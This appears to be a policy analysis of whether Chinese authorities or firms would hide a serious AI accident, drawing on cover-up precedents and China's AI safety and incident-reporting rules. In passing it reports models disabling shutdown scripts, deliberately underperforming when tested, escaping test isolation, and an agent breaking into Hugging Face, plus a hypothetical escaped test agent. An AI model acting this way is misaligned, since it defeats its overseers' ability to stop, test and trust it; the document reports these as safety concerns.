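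Greenstone and colleagues could test 74 cities individually, and 33 showed a statistically significant jump. Chance alone would have produced about two. Cheating was common, then, but more than half of the cities showed no clear sign of it. It was worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, while a measure of local corruption predicted little. The pattern across pollutants also points to promotion as the motive. PM10 nearly always determined the index Beijing used to judge a city, and the jumps for two pollutants that mattered less were small or statistically insignificant. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) notes that online searches for face masks and air filters rose once people could see better data, so the false figures had probably kept many people from protecting themselves.

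Both studies show the same incentive. The central government wants fewer deaths or cleaner air, but it can't watch every mine and chimney, so it sets a target and asks local officials for the numbers. Those officials can meet the target by solving the problem or by falsifying the numbers, which is often easier. The Institute of Medicine describes the same incentive during SARS, when officials at all levels feared that reporting any mishap would hurt their chances of promotion. It adds that this happens in other countries too, but that citizens' groups there can check and report what officials do, which makes it harder for officials to lie to their superiors.

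After monitoring was automated, city officials could still interfere with the stations, for instance by spraying water near the sensors. To prevent this, the government handed the stations to six private companies in 2016. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then became much more likely to give other government contracts to the company that ran their stations. After such contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. The effect appeared only where city leaders were young enough to be promoted. By a rough calculation, it cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in the affected cities.

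Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, offers less sinister explanations for some of this. A city may hire a company it already deals with for convenience. Polluters may also have moved a few kilometres away from a station, which would lower its readings without any tampering but leave the satellite's much coarser average unchanged. But Yang also describes a proven case in Linfen, in northern China, where people blocked sensors and sprayed them with water. The authorities detained 16 people, including officials and staff of the private operator, and a former head of the environmental bureau went to prison for two years. The private operators' role is a warning for any plan to have outside firms audit AI developers, if the developers can also offer those firms other work.

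### Deceiving Beijing and being deceived by it

The death ceilings and the air readings show local officials misleading the central government. The leadership was also misled in the second phase of SARS, when Beijing's city government and the army kept figures from it. A foreign government that asked about the outbreak on 2 April 2003 might have received a sincere but wrong assurance that SARS was under control.

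The central government most clearly hid what it knew during the six days in January 2020. The directives after Wenzhou also restricted what the public could learn, though Beijing later published the main findings. The central government may also have hidden the submarine accident, but outsiders don't know when the navy told the leadership, or how much.

When Beijing finds out that local officials have lied, it often punishes them publicly. Fewsmith notes that the authorities had dismissed at least 120 officials over SARS by 8 May 2003. The central government also ordered the automated monitoring that exposed its own cities, partly because hourly readings from the US embassy had made people doubt the official ones. Central and local officials therefore don't always want the same facts hidden. Beijing has strong reasons to want accurate reports from local officials, but it may not pass them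 on, and the treatment of Jiang shows that it may punish the person who reveals a lie as well as the officials who told it. Kelley made a similar point to Joe Webster, adding that whistleblowers in China have almost no protection and little prospect of being heard.

### Do the precedents apply to AI?

The famous cases are flawed evidence because they include only cover-ups that were exposed. Leaving out the successful ones may make China look more honest than it is. The list also leaves out accidents that officials reported promptly, because nobody remembers them, and this makes China look less honest than it is. The cases alone give us no good way to tell which omission is larger. The air-monitor study avoids most of this problem by including the honest cities.

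Companies in democracies have also hidden accidents, even with a free press and competitive elections, as two cases from Japan show. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for General Electric, told Japan's government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company had concealed damage at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Officials gave his name to the company. In 2002 the company admitted to falsifying inspection records since the 1980s, and its president and chairman resigned. The government eventually ordered Japan's power companies to check their past records, and in 2007 another of them, Hokuriku Electric, admitted that an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction had run for about 15 minutes at its Shika plant in 1999, in a reactor that was shut down for inspection. Managers had kept it from the regulator for almost eight years, far longer than the seven weeks of SARS in Beijing.

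Some American officials also seem to manipulate air monitoring. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors where officials seemed to stop sampling strategically. One monitor in New Jersey took a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. The problem looks considerably more widespread in China, though the methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

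A more serious doubt is that AI companies may not resemble mines and city governments. AI has no known death ceiling, so a mayor has no AI accident figure to keep below a limit. The few leading developers deal with national regulators, so there are fewer layers of officials where a report can get stuck. They are also based in some of China's richest cities, and Greenstone and colleagues found less false reporting in richer places.

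Other differences make AI accidents easier to hide. A mine collapse leaves bodies and grieving families, whereas a failed test of a model may leave only log files that the company controls. Beijing's targets for AI adoption also give local officials an incentive to push it, and an official who has promised rapid adoption may not welcome news of an accident. If the government one day sets numerical targets for AI safety and lets companies or cities report their own results, the experience with death ceilings suggests that some would underreport accidents.

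### Which ways of finding out would still work

The methods that exposed these deceptions would not all work for AI.

| What exposed the deception | Where it worked | What it would need in an AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and independent instruments | The submarine; city air readings | Physical damage or a change in the surroundings, as when a vehicle crashes or a power grid fails |
| Bystanders with phones | Wenzhou | Harm in public, and some sign that an AI system caused it |
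| An insider | SARS; Fukushima | An employee who saw the accident or its records and will take the risk of speaking |
| Cases turning up abroad | COVID-19 | A system that reaches foreign computers or users |
| Odd patterns in official figures | Death ceilings | Several years of regular accident counts |

The first two need a physical trace, so they should work quite well for robotaxis, factory robots and AI that controls infrastructure, but hardly at all for a model that deceives its testers or breaks out of a test environment. Such an accident resembles the chain reaction at Shika, which outsiders could not see and which became known when the government made companies check their own records. An escaped agent that enters someone else's computers does leave traces there, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face, but the owner has to notice them and work out where the agent came from.

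### How far to change one's mind

The precedents are mostly evidence about d in the earlier formula, the chance that an accident becomes public. They provide much less evidence about p, the chance that one happens. But false figures can also make accidents more likely over time, because faults that go unreported are not repaired.

Evidence from other industries supports the claim that the people responsible for a serious AI accident in China would keep it for weeks or longer from someone entitled to know. We would be perhaps twice as likely to see this evidence if the claim were true as if it were false. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely should therefore move to about 67%, someone at 20% to about 33%, and someone at 80% to about 89%. The factor of two is a judgement, and 1.5 or 3 would also be defensible. A much larger factor would be hard to justify, because AI companies differ from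 city governments and because the Japanese record shows that long cover-ups also happen under very different political systems. The air study alone would justify a far bigger shift for a claim about how Chinese cities report figures on which their leaders' careers depend.

These cases give little support to the claim that Beijing could permanently hide an AI disaster with thousands of victims. The authorities lost control of the story within days at Wenzhou and within weeks in both epidemics, but those events left physical evidence and had many witnesses. The cases don't show that an accident seen by only a few engineers would also become public.

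## Judging whether Beijing puts speed above safety

Past cover-ups help us judge whether news of an AI accident would get out, but not whether China's leaders care more about speed than about preventing the accident. We have to judge that from AI policy itself.

Speeches are the weakest evidence of a government's priorities, because leaders who don't care about safety can still praise it. Spending is better evidence but hard to interpret in China, because money for *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", may pay for censorship or cyber defence as well as accident prevention. The best evidence is what officials do when speed and safety conflict, but even that is informative only if a government with other priorities would probably have acted differently.

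### From the 2017 plan to the 2023 rules

In 2017 the State Council published China's first comprehensive plan for AI. According to the China Media Project, the plan named a stronger international position as AI's main benefit, followed by security and economic growth. A year later Xi told the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior Party leaders, that AI was a "strategic lever" in the global technology race. The 2017 plan also set the safety goal of having the first AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI risks by 2025. But in August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting only that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

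Chinese regulators have written rules for one technology at a time rather than one general law. They have kept a register of algorithms since 2022, and the Interim Measures for generative AI services came into force in August 2023. Under these measures, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, but the final text requires only effective measures to improve it. Chinese developers were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT, so the change suggests that officials will soften even a rule about content when it threatens to hold the industry back.

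The generative AI measures do not cover research or internal use. This is a large gap, because a model can cause an accident before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. If a Chinese company's model escaped in the same way, the measures would not apply, though cybersecurity law might.

### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The CAC has not rushed to issue further binding AI law since then. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the CAC keeps its influence through a framework that TC260 updates every year.

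Successive versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* have treated loss of control as less hypothetical. The September 2024 version says nobody can rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The version published a year later adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence as the possible trigger and makes preventing loss of control a governing principle. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that people need to be vigilant about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control.

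TC260 also describes events that have already happened, none of which involve political content. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts so they could keep working, and of others that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. It also describes models that broke out of isolation to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control or interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust.

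In a single sentence, the framework gives development and safety equal weight, calls innovation the "first priority", and makes risk prevention the "starting point" of the whole effort. It also calls for regulators to leave new technology room for trial and error but to act promptly against threats to human survival. Critics and defenders of Beijing can both quote the framework accurately, so its wording can't settle whether Beijing puts speed above safety.

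The framework is non-binding guidance, but some firmer measures are on the way. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They also want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026) reported in September that China was drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If the standard covers testing and internal use, it could close the gap left by the 2023 measures.

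The framework is also some evidence of how much Xi's statements matter. In July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". One of his four proposals there was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. Within two months TC260 had adopted both phrases, the second as a guiding principle. Xi's words therefore reach the people who write technical guidance, but they have not yet led to a rule on loss of control that would force a company to give anything up.

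### Spreading AI through the economy

The strongest evidence for the accusation that Beijing puts speed first is its drive for AI adoption. In 2025 the State Council set targets of 70% AI penetration across society and the economy within about two years and above 90% by 2030. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) adds that the latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for development. Local governments attract AI businesses with funding and cheaper rent.

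The China Media Project argues that provincial governments have long overridden safety rules to promote growth. The falsified air readings and accident figures from other industries fit that pattern.

Some Party writers seem to regard deployment as a way to improve the technology. Red Flag Manuscript, a magazine of Party theory, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more of?"), in which one contributor, Yang Jianlei, writes that AI must leave the laboratory and learn in the complex, real settings of thousands of industries. An engineer might object that a system that learns on a factory floor also makes its mistakes there. Yang also treats the panic about machines replacing people as a misconception that could lead to strategic misjudgement.

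But spreading AI quickly carries different risks from racing to build the most powerful system. A country that puts existing models into every hospital and factory exposes more people to ordinary failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or a badly steered robot. The risk of losing control of AI depends more on how capable and autonomous the models are. Adoption targets are therefore good evidence that Beijing accepts more risk of ordinary failures, but weaker evidence that it would take chances with an AI it might be unable to switch off.

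Open-weight models are a harder case for China's defenders. TC260 acknowledges in the framework that users can remove these models' safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy after release. Beijing still promotes openness as a national strategy. The China Media Project notes that Xi promised in November 2025 to deepen international open-source cooperation, and thinks this rules out reversing the policy. So officials know about the hazard and accept it, partly because openness speeds up Chinese science and wins users abroad.

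Openness also has safety benefits. TC260 complains that outsiders can hardly audit closed models. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. A government that cared a great deal about safety might therefore choose openness, but it would probably also limit the capabilities that developers may release to everyone. No such limit is publicly known in China.

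### Why Beijing rejected Amodei's slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", a coordinated slowdown in developing the most capable models, and wrote that it would require cooperation with China. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that China would not put at risk after years of narrowing the gap.

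The terms would have been unattractive to almost any Chinese government. Amodei wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, interviewed for *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power.

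The refusal is only weak evidence that Beijing puts speed above safety. Suppose Beijing would reject such an offer 98% of the time if it put speed first, and 90% of the time if it put safety first. These figures are invented, but even a government that put safety first would clearly be likely to refuse. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should then raise the probability that Beijing puts speed first from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90), or about 52%. An offer to slow both countries equally, with no new chip restrictions, would be a much better test.

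Beijing rejected the plan but still acknowledged the danger. On 14 September, the day the Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering", TC260 released Framework 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). The drafters must have done most of their work before Amodei's essay appeared, so they were hardly responding to it. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Concordia is not a neutral observer, but the framework's passages on self-improvement and loss of control support Wagner's view.

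### Eric Xu's case for going faster

Five days after Amodei's essay, Eric Xu of Huawei said that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could feel the risks that American companies reported. The remark sounds reckless, but Huawei itself published the exchange on 5 October, according to IT Home's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) ("Huawei's Eric Xu responds to American peers' calls to slow AI development"). In that version, Xu adds that Chinese developers may come to feel as the Americans do once they reach the same level. He also called for balancing AI development with risk management.

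The premise is partly true. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who agreed that people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because AI progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. But Chinese developers can read about those dangers without running into them, as TC260's drafters evidently did when they described models that break out of tests. Some of the danger had also already reached China, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a test environment.

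Xu is not a government official, and Huawei has a commercial interest as the main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that AI developers need. Xu said on the same day that the company could not make enough to meet demand. His remark is good evidence of what a powerful company wants from the government. Gao Wen's statement that "Development is paramount" is better evidence of official thinking, because Gao is a member of a national advisory committee.

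### Political control and accident prevention

The China Media Project grants that China regulates AI heavily, but argues that the regulators mainly protect the Party. One set of the standards that companies must meet before they launch a model took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The questions cover 31 risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values". The China Media Project found that academic research and public art can count as extremism in a set of sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped to write.

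This is a strong objection to using the number of Chinese rules as evidence of caution. Some of the 31 risks do match international concerns, and the process may teach companies to test routinely before release. But testing a model's answers reveals little about its actions, so a developer could pass every question about Taiwan and still have an agent that deletes a customer's files.

Zhong Yan makes the same point in a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in for the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong (2026) writes that even if people could guarantee that every sentence an AI produces is safe, they could not be sure that what it finally does is safe. An agent might combine hundreds of small, harmless steps into something its designers never imagined.

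The objection applies to some Chinese measures more than to others, because they differ in what they control and in how much force they have:

| Measure | What it mainly controls | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) and the standards used for filing (2025) | The answers of public chatbots, including political content and some harms to users | Yes, before a public launch |
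| Guidelines on agents (May 2026) | The actions of agents, including "operational loss of control" | They instruct developers but are weaker than a law |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Everything from false answers to loss of control | No |
| National standard for agent safety | The actions of agents | It will, but it was still a draft in September 2026 |

The measures on political content are older and stricter than those on dangerous actions. The China Media Project is right about the first row of the table, but its 2025 criticism predates the other three measures. According to The News International, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told The Guardian that Beijing had shifted its attention in 2026 from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. Wang also warned that neither China nor the United States seemed prepared for a real loss of control.

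The Supreme People's Court, in an opinion on AI, takes a fault-based approach to harm from generative AI software, so victims must show more than the harm itself. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the official commentary calls for more care from developers as their systems become more autonomous, and that the standard is stricter for robots. This gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that is unrelated to socialist values, although it leaves software developers fairly well protected.

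### What Party outlets and experts tell Chinese readers

People in China do talk about AI doom, although Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference in September 2026 that nobody there does. Two months earlier, Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, had said at the World Peace Forum that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction "has always existed". The forum is an international event, so the speech was partly for a foreign audience, but Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), whose title quotes Zeng's remark, reported it to Chinese readers. In January, the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, had also printed a conversation with Zeng for its domestic readers about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, "Why the world is paying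 attention to superintelligence").

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI pursuing aims people never intended, and that humanity might not survive it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought no Chinese outlet of such authority had warned of existential risk so strongly before. Officials and Party members read the journal for guidance, so the article is unlikely to have been written to impress foreigners. But it may reflect only the journal's view, and it did not call for a slowdown.

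A warning in Chinese can also serve a political purpose. Zhong blames the Hugging Face incident on the American preference for letting the market lead, and concludes that China should never refuse to develop AI because of its risks. A Party journal risks little by publishing worries about an American company's accident, so an article about a Chinese model that escaped from its developer would be much stronger evidence of concern.

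These writings count against the idea that Chinese leaders are unaware of the risks or dismiss them. But a government can take a risk seriously and still accept it, perhaps because it expects a rival to do so anyway. American executives who warn of catastrophe while training larger models are in much the same position.

### What Beijing has been willing to give up

Beijing has been willing to slow AI companies down for political control. It requires them to file public chatbots with the CAC before launch, which delays products and makes developers spend money on filtering and testing. Beijing softened the draft rules but kept the filing requirement, even though China was behind the United States in AI. If speed came before everything else, the CAC would have dropped the requirement.

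The clearest sacrifice for accident prevention is the reported freeze on new licences for autonomous vehicles after the robotaxi failure in Wuhan, because Beijing wants to lead that industry. One would expect such a freeze from officials who care about accidents, at least those that happen in the street where thousands of people can see them. The court's harsher standard for robots fits this pattern.

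Officials are not publicly known to have made a comparable sacrifice with a frontier model by delaying or withdrawing it because it might escape control. There is also no known case of them pushing out a model to meet a target when they knew it was dangerous in this way. Regulators could have held a model back quietly, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence in both directions.

The record therefore supports a narrower charge than Kelley's. Beijing seems to put political control first and rapid development second, with the prevention of AI accidents behind both but rising in priority. It will slow a technology down after visible physical harm. It is unknown whether it would do the same for a danger that only engineers can see, and the claim that it sacrifices safety for "supremacy" assumes that it would not.

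The next test may come from Zhipu, which wants its next model to be "fully self-training", something close to the self-acceleration that TC260 tells people to watch. If regulators delay the model until Zhipu proves it can stop it, they will have given up some speed for safety. If they let it go ahead with only the usual questions about socialist values, Drexel and Kelley will have a much better example for their argument than any they had in 2023.

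## What Chinese rules require to be reported, and to whom

China has no general law on AI accidents. If a company's AI system goes wrong there, its duty to report comes mainly from the rules on cybersecurity incidents, which the CAC wrote with hackers, data leaks and outages in mind. These rules matter for the charge of concealment because they determine which officials must be told about an accident, and therefore when staying silent is illegal.

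### Which events a company must report

The CAC issued its measures on incident reporting on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the reporting duties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The measures add the procedure for reporting.

The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, in China Law Library's English translation, require network operators to report cybersecurity incidents. The term covers anyone who builds or runs a network in China, or provides services through one. That includes practically every AI developer in the country, foreign ones included, and the text has no exemption for research. The 2023 generative AI measures do exempt research, so a laboratory that is still testing a model may have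 no duties under them but still have some under the cybersecurity procedures.

A cybersecurity incident has to harm a network, an information system, or the data and applications on it, and also have a bad effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human error or a software defect, so an AI agent that misbehaves without any attacker can cause a reportable incident. A hospital's AI that gives one patient a wrong diagnosis probably can't, because the hospital's network is unharmed and a single injury hardly affects society. That would still be an AI accident, and perhaps other rules would cover it, such as those on medical devices.

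Operators grade their own incidents on four levels: general, relatively large, major and particularly major. They do not have to report general incidents. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) lists the thresholds for each of the other levels, and crossing any one of them is normally enough to place an incident at that level.

| Effect of the incident | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
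|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Critical infrastructure stops completely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Reposts of illegal content from a hacked site | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

These thresholds are high for most AI accidents but low for banned content. If a hacker gets a banned slogan reposted 1,000 times, the incident receives the same grade as one that causes a loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). This fits the China Media Project's argument that Chinese regulators worry most about political content.

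None of the numerical thresholds is based on what an AI system tried to do or how close it came to causing harm. A catch-all provision covers any other incident that seriously threatens national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. A regulator could use it to demand a report about a dangerous agent, but a company could just as easily decide that it doesn't require one.

### Deadlines and penalties

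The clock starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident. The CAC's published answers to journalists set out how long each kind of operator has:

- An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to tell the police and the department responsible for protecting that infrastructure. If the incident is major or worse, the department has another half hour to tell the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security.
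- A central Party or government body has two hours to tell its own cybersecurity office, which has one more hour to tell the national CAC if the incident is major or worse.
- Everyone else, including most AI developers, has four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office. The provincial office has one hour to pass on news of a major or worse incident.

News of a major incident at an ordinary company should therefore reach the national regulator within five hours. That leaves provincial officials little time to withhold bad news, as Beijing's city government did with SARS. But this process works only if the company recognises the incident and grades its severity honestly. Reports of a relatively large incident can also stop at the provincial office, because the duty to pass them upward applies only to the top two levels of severity.

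The first report must identify the company and the system, describe the damage and the response, and give a preliminary view of the cause. A company that doesn't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first. It then has 24 hours to supply the rest according to the China Law Library translation, or 72 hours according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* (2025). Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company must send a fuller report on the causes, the damage, the people responsible and the lessons.

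A company that hires a contractor to run its system must still report incidents itself. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) explains that the contractor only has to inform its client and help with the paperwork. A developer that rents computing power or buys security monitoring therefore can't leave the reporting to its supplier.

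The measures set no fines of their own. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, the maximum fine for the most serious violations is 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for an organisation and 1 million yuan for an individual. The individual fine would be a significant sum for an engineer or manager, while the organisation's fine would be negligible for a company the size of Alibaba. Regulators must punish more heavily when a late, missing, false or concealed report leads to serious harm. They may reduce or waive the penalty for a company that took sensible precautions and reported on time.

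Heavier penalties depend on the harm caused, so a company that hides a near miss risks only the ordinary penalties, and only if it was required to report the near miss. The follow-up report must also say who was to blame, which may discourage candour. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends a "blameless postmortem", an investigation that looks for failures without punishing anyone, because the people closest to an accident are then more likely to speak honestly.

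Employees and members of the public can also report incidents through a hotline (12387), a website or the messaging app WeChat. In principle, an engineer could bypass a manager and report an incident directly, but the measures offer no protection from dismissal for doing so.

### The emergency guide for generative AI

On 22 September 2025, TC260 published a guide to handling emergencies in generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Zhang and colleagues trace the categories to a general cybersecurity standard and note that the guide also covers model tampering and backdoors.

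The guide has four levels of severity, like the reporting measures, but defines them differently. A provider considers how important the affected service and data are, how much business it has lost and how much harm society has suffered. AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, lists large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the level below.

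The guide then describes four phases for a provider to follow. The provider should prepare by forming a response team and holding drills, then monitor the model's inputs and outputs in real time. When something goes wrong, it should contain the damage, suspending the service or retraining the model if necessary, and notify regulators if the incident is significant. Afterwards it should investigate and update its plans.

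All this is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. But in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance gets another upgrade"), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators can use TC260's non-binding safety framework as a standard for assessing companies. They could presumably use the emergency guide in the same way. A serious failure of an AI service may also be a cybersecurity incident, which the law requires the company to report.

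A bigger limitation is that the guide addresses companies that already offer a service, and *AI Safety in China* found no mention of loss of control in it. The guide would give a laboratory little help in deciding whom to call if an unreleased model tried to avoid being shut down.

The guide is part of a wider effort to treat AI as a possible source of national emergencies. In February 2025 the government published a new National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the risks to monitor and prevent. Two months later Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks.

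They may be right, but a developer can't tell from a list of hazards what to report or where. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe preparedness as underdeveloped. They propose, among other things, a dedicated channel for frontier developers to disclose incidents to the authorities, which suggests that no good channel exists yet.

### AI rules added in 2026

Chinese regulators issued several sets of AI rules in 2026, but published summaries mention no specific duty to report an AI accident. The amended Cybersecurity Law now has an article on AI, under which the state will improve risk monitoring and safety oversight. *AI Safety in China* noted that the article creates no new obligations for developers.

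On 2 April, ten institutions issued rules requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which review AI projects before they begin. On 10 April, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, services that offer continuous emotional interaction. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a provider must intervene and contact a guardian or an emergency contact when a user appears to be at risk of suicide. This comes closer to a duty to tell someone about an AI-related danger, but it is owed only to the individual user.

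The companion rules also require a security assessment. University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI* lists triggers that include a launch, a major technical change, and passing 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. In the December 2025 draft, the provider had to send its report to the provincial regulator, according to Insurance Journal's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025). Officials can learn from the assessment what might go wrong with a service, but a later accident would not by itself trigger a new one.

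The mandatory standard for agents could still introduce an AI-specific reporting duty. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in July that the project had been approved and that standard-setters had published separate draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. If the final standard requires developers to log unauthorised actions and report the serious ones, it would cover accidents that the cybersecurity thresholds miss.

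Foreigners may be slow to learn of such a change. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) warned that China's standards-setting body had recently become less transparent. The absence of any known reporting duty is therefore decent evidence that no prominent law imposes one, but weaker evidence that no technical standard or private instruction to companies does.

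### Telling the state and telling the public

Every report under the cybersecurity measures goes to a government body. The measures do not require the company to publish its report, or the CAC to publish the reports it receives, or even their number. Outsiders may therefore learn nothing about an incident even when the company has met every deadline and reported its mistakes frankly, without concealing anything. California's law on frontier developers works the same way, so this arrangement is not unique to one-party states.

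The measures make it more likely that Beijing knows of a large AI accident, but they do little to raise d, the chance that such an accident becomes public. Even if every company obeys, a lack of public accident reports from China is therefore about as uninformative as it was before November 2025.

Some other laws do entitle people outside government to information. The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to notify people whose data has leaked, unless the company has taken steps that effectively prevent harm. The Emergency Response Law requires governments to release information about emergencies promptly, but it also forbids fabricating or knowingly spreading false information about them. Most AI accidents would fall well short of the law's definition of an emergency. In an emergency, a journalist or employee would have good reason to wait for the official account, because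 the authorities might decide that an unofficial one was false.

China also limits what companies and researchers may publish about software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder into a system. Rules issued by three government agencies in 2021 give the maker of a flawed network product two days to report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Nobody may normally publish the flaw before the maker has a fix, or share unpublished details with a foreign organisation or person other than the maker. Waiting for a fix is ordinary good practice everywhere, because early publication helps attackers. The early report to the state and the ban on telling other foreigners are more unusual.

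In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source program used all over the world, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the division for six months because the division had not told the ministry promptly. A Chinese AI company that discovers a flaw through an accident would probably consider this case before sharing the details abroad.

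State secrecy limits disclosure more broadly. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, protects information about science, technology and the economy as well as defence, if a leak could harm national security or interests. Officials must also protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could still cause some harm if leaked. An incident report in a regulator's files might well qualify. Under the reporting measures, incidents involving state secrets go through separate channels, so an accident with a military AI system might never enter the CAC's ordinary records.

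Chinese authorities do publish some information about AI failures. When the agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, the industry ministry issued a public warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. The national cyber emergency team later warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. Both notices came early enough for users to act on them, but neither included information on whether any organisations had lost data, or which ones.

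### A test agent that reaches another company's server

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou is testing an unreleased agent. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, the agent leaves the test environment and reaches a server belonging to a logistics company in Shenzhen, where it reads some files and changes a few settings. At 9 a.m. the developer's engineers notice and stop it. The server keeps working, and the logistics company has noticed nothing.

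The developer first has to decide whether this is a cybersecurity incident. A software failure can cause one, and someone could argue that unauthorised access is harm in itself, but the effect on society or the economy is hard to find. Even if the developer accepts that an incident has occurred, it would probably grade it as general, because nobody has lost 5 million yuan and no infrastructure has stopped working. It would then not have to tell the CAC.

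A cautious lawyer might still advise calling the provincial office, because the catch-all for threats to national security or public order is so vague. If the incident did qualify, the deadline would be one o'clock that afternoon, four hours after the engineers became aware of it, and the seven hours before they noticed would not count.

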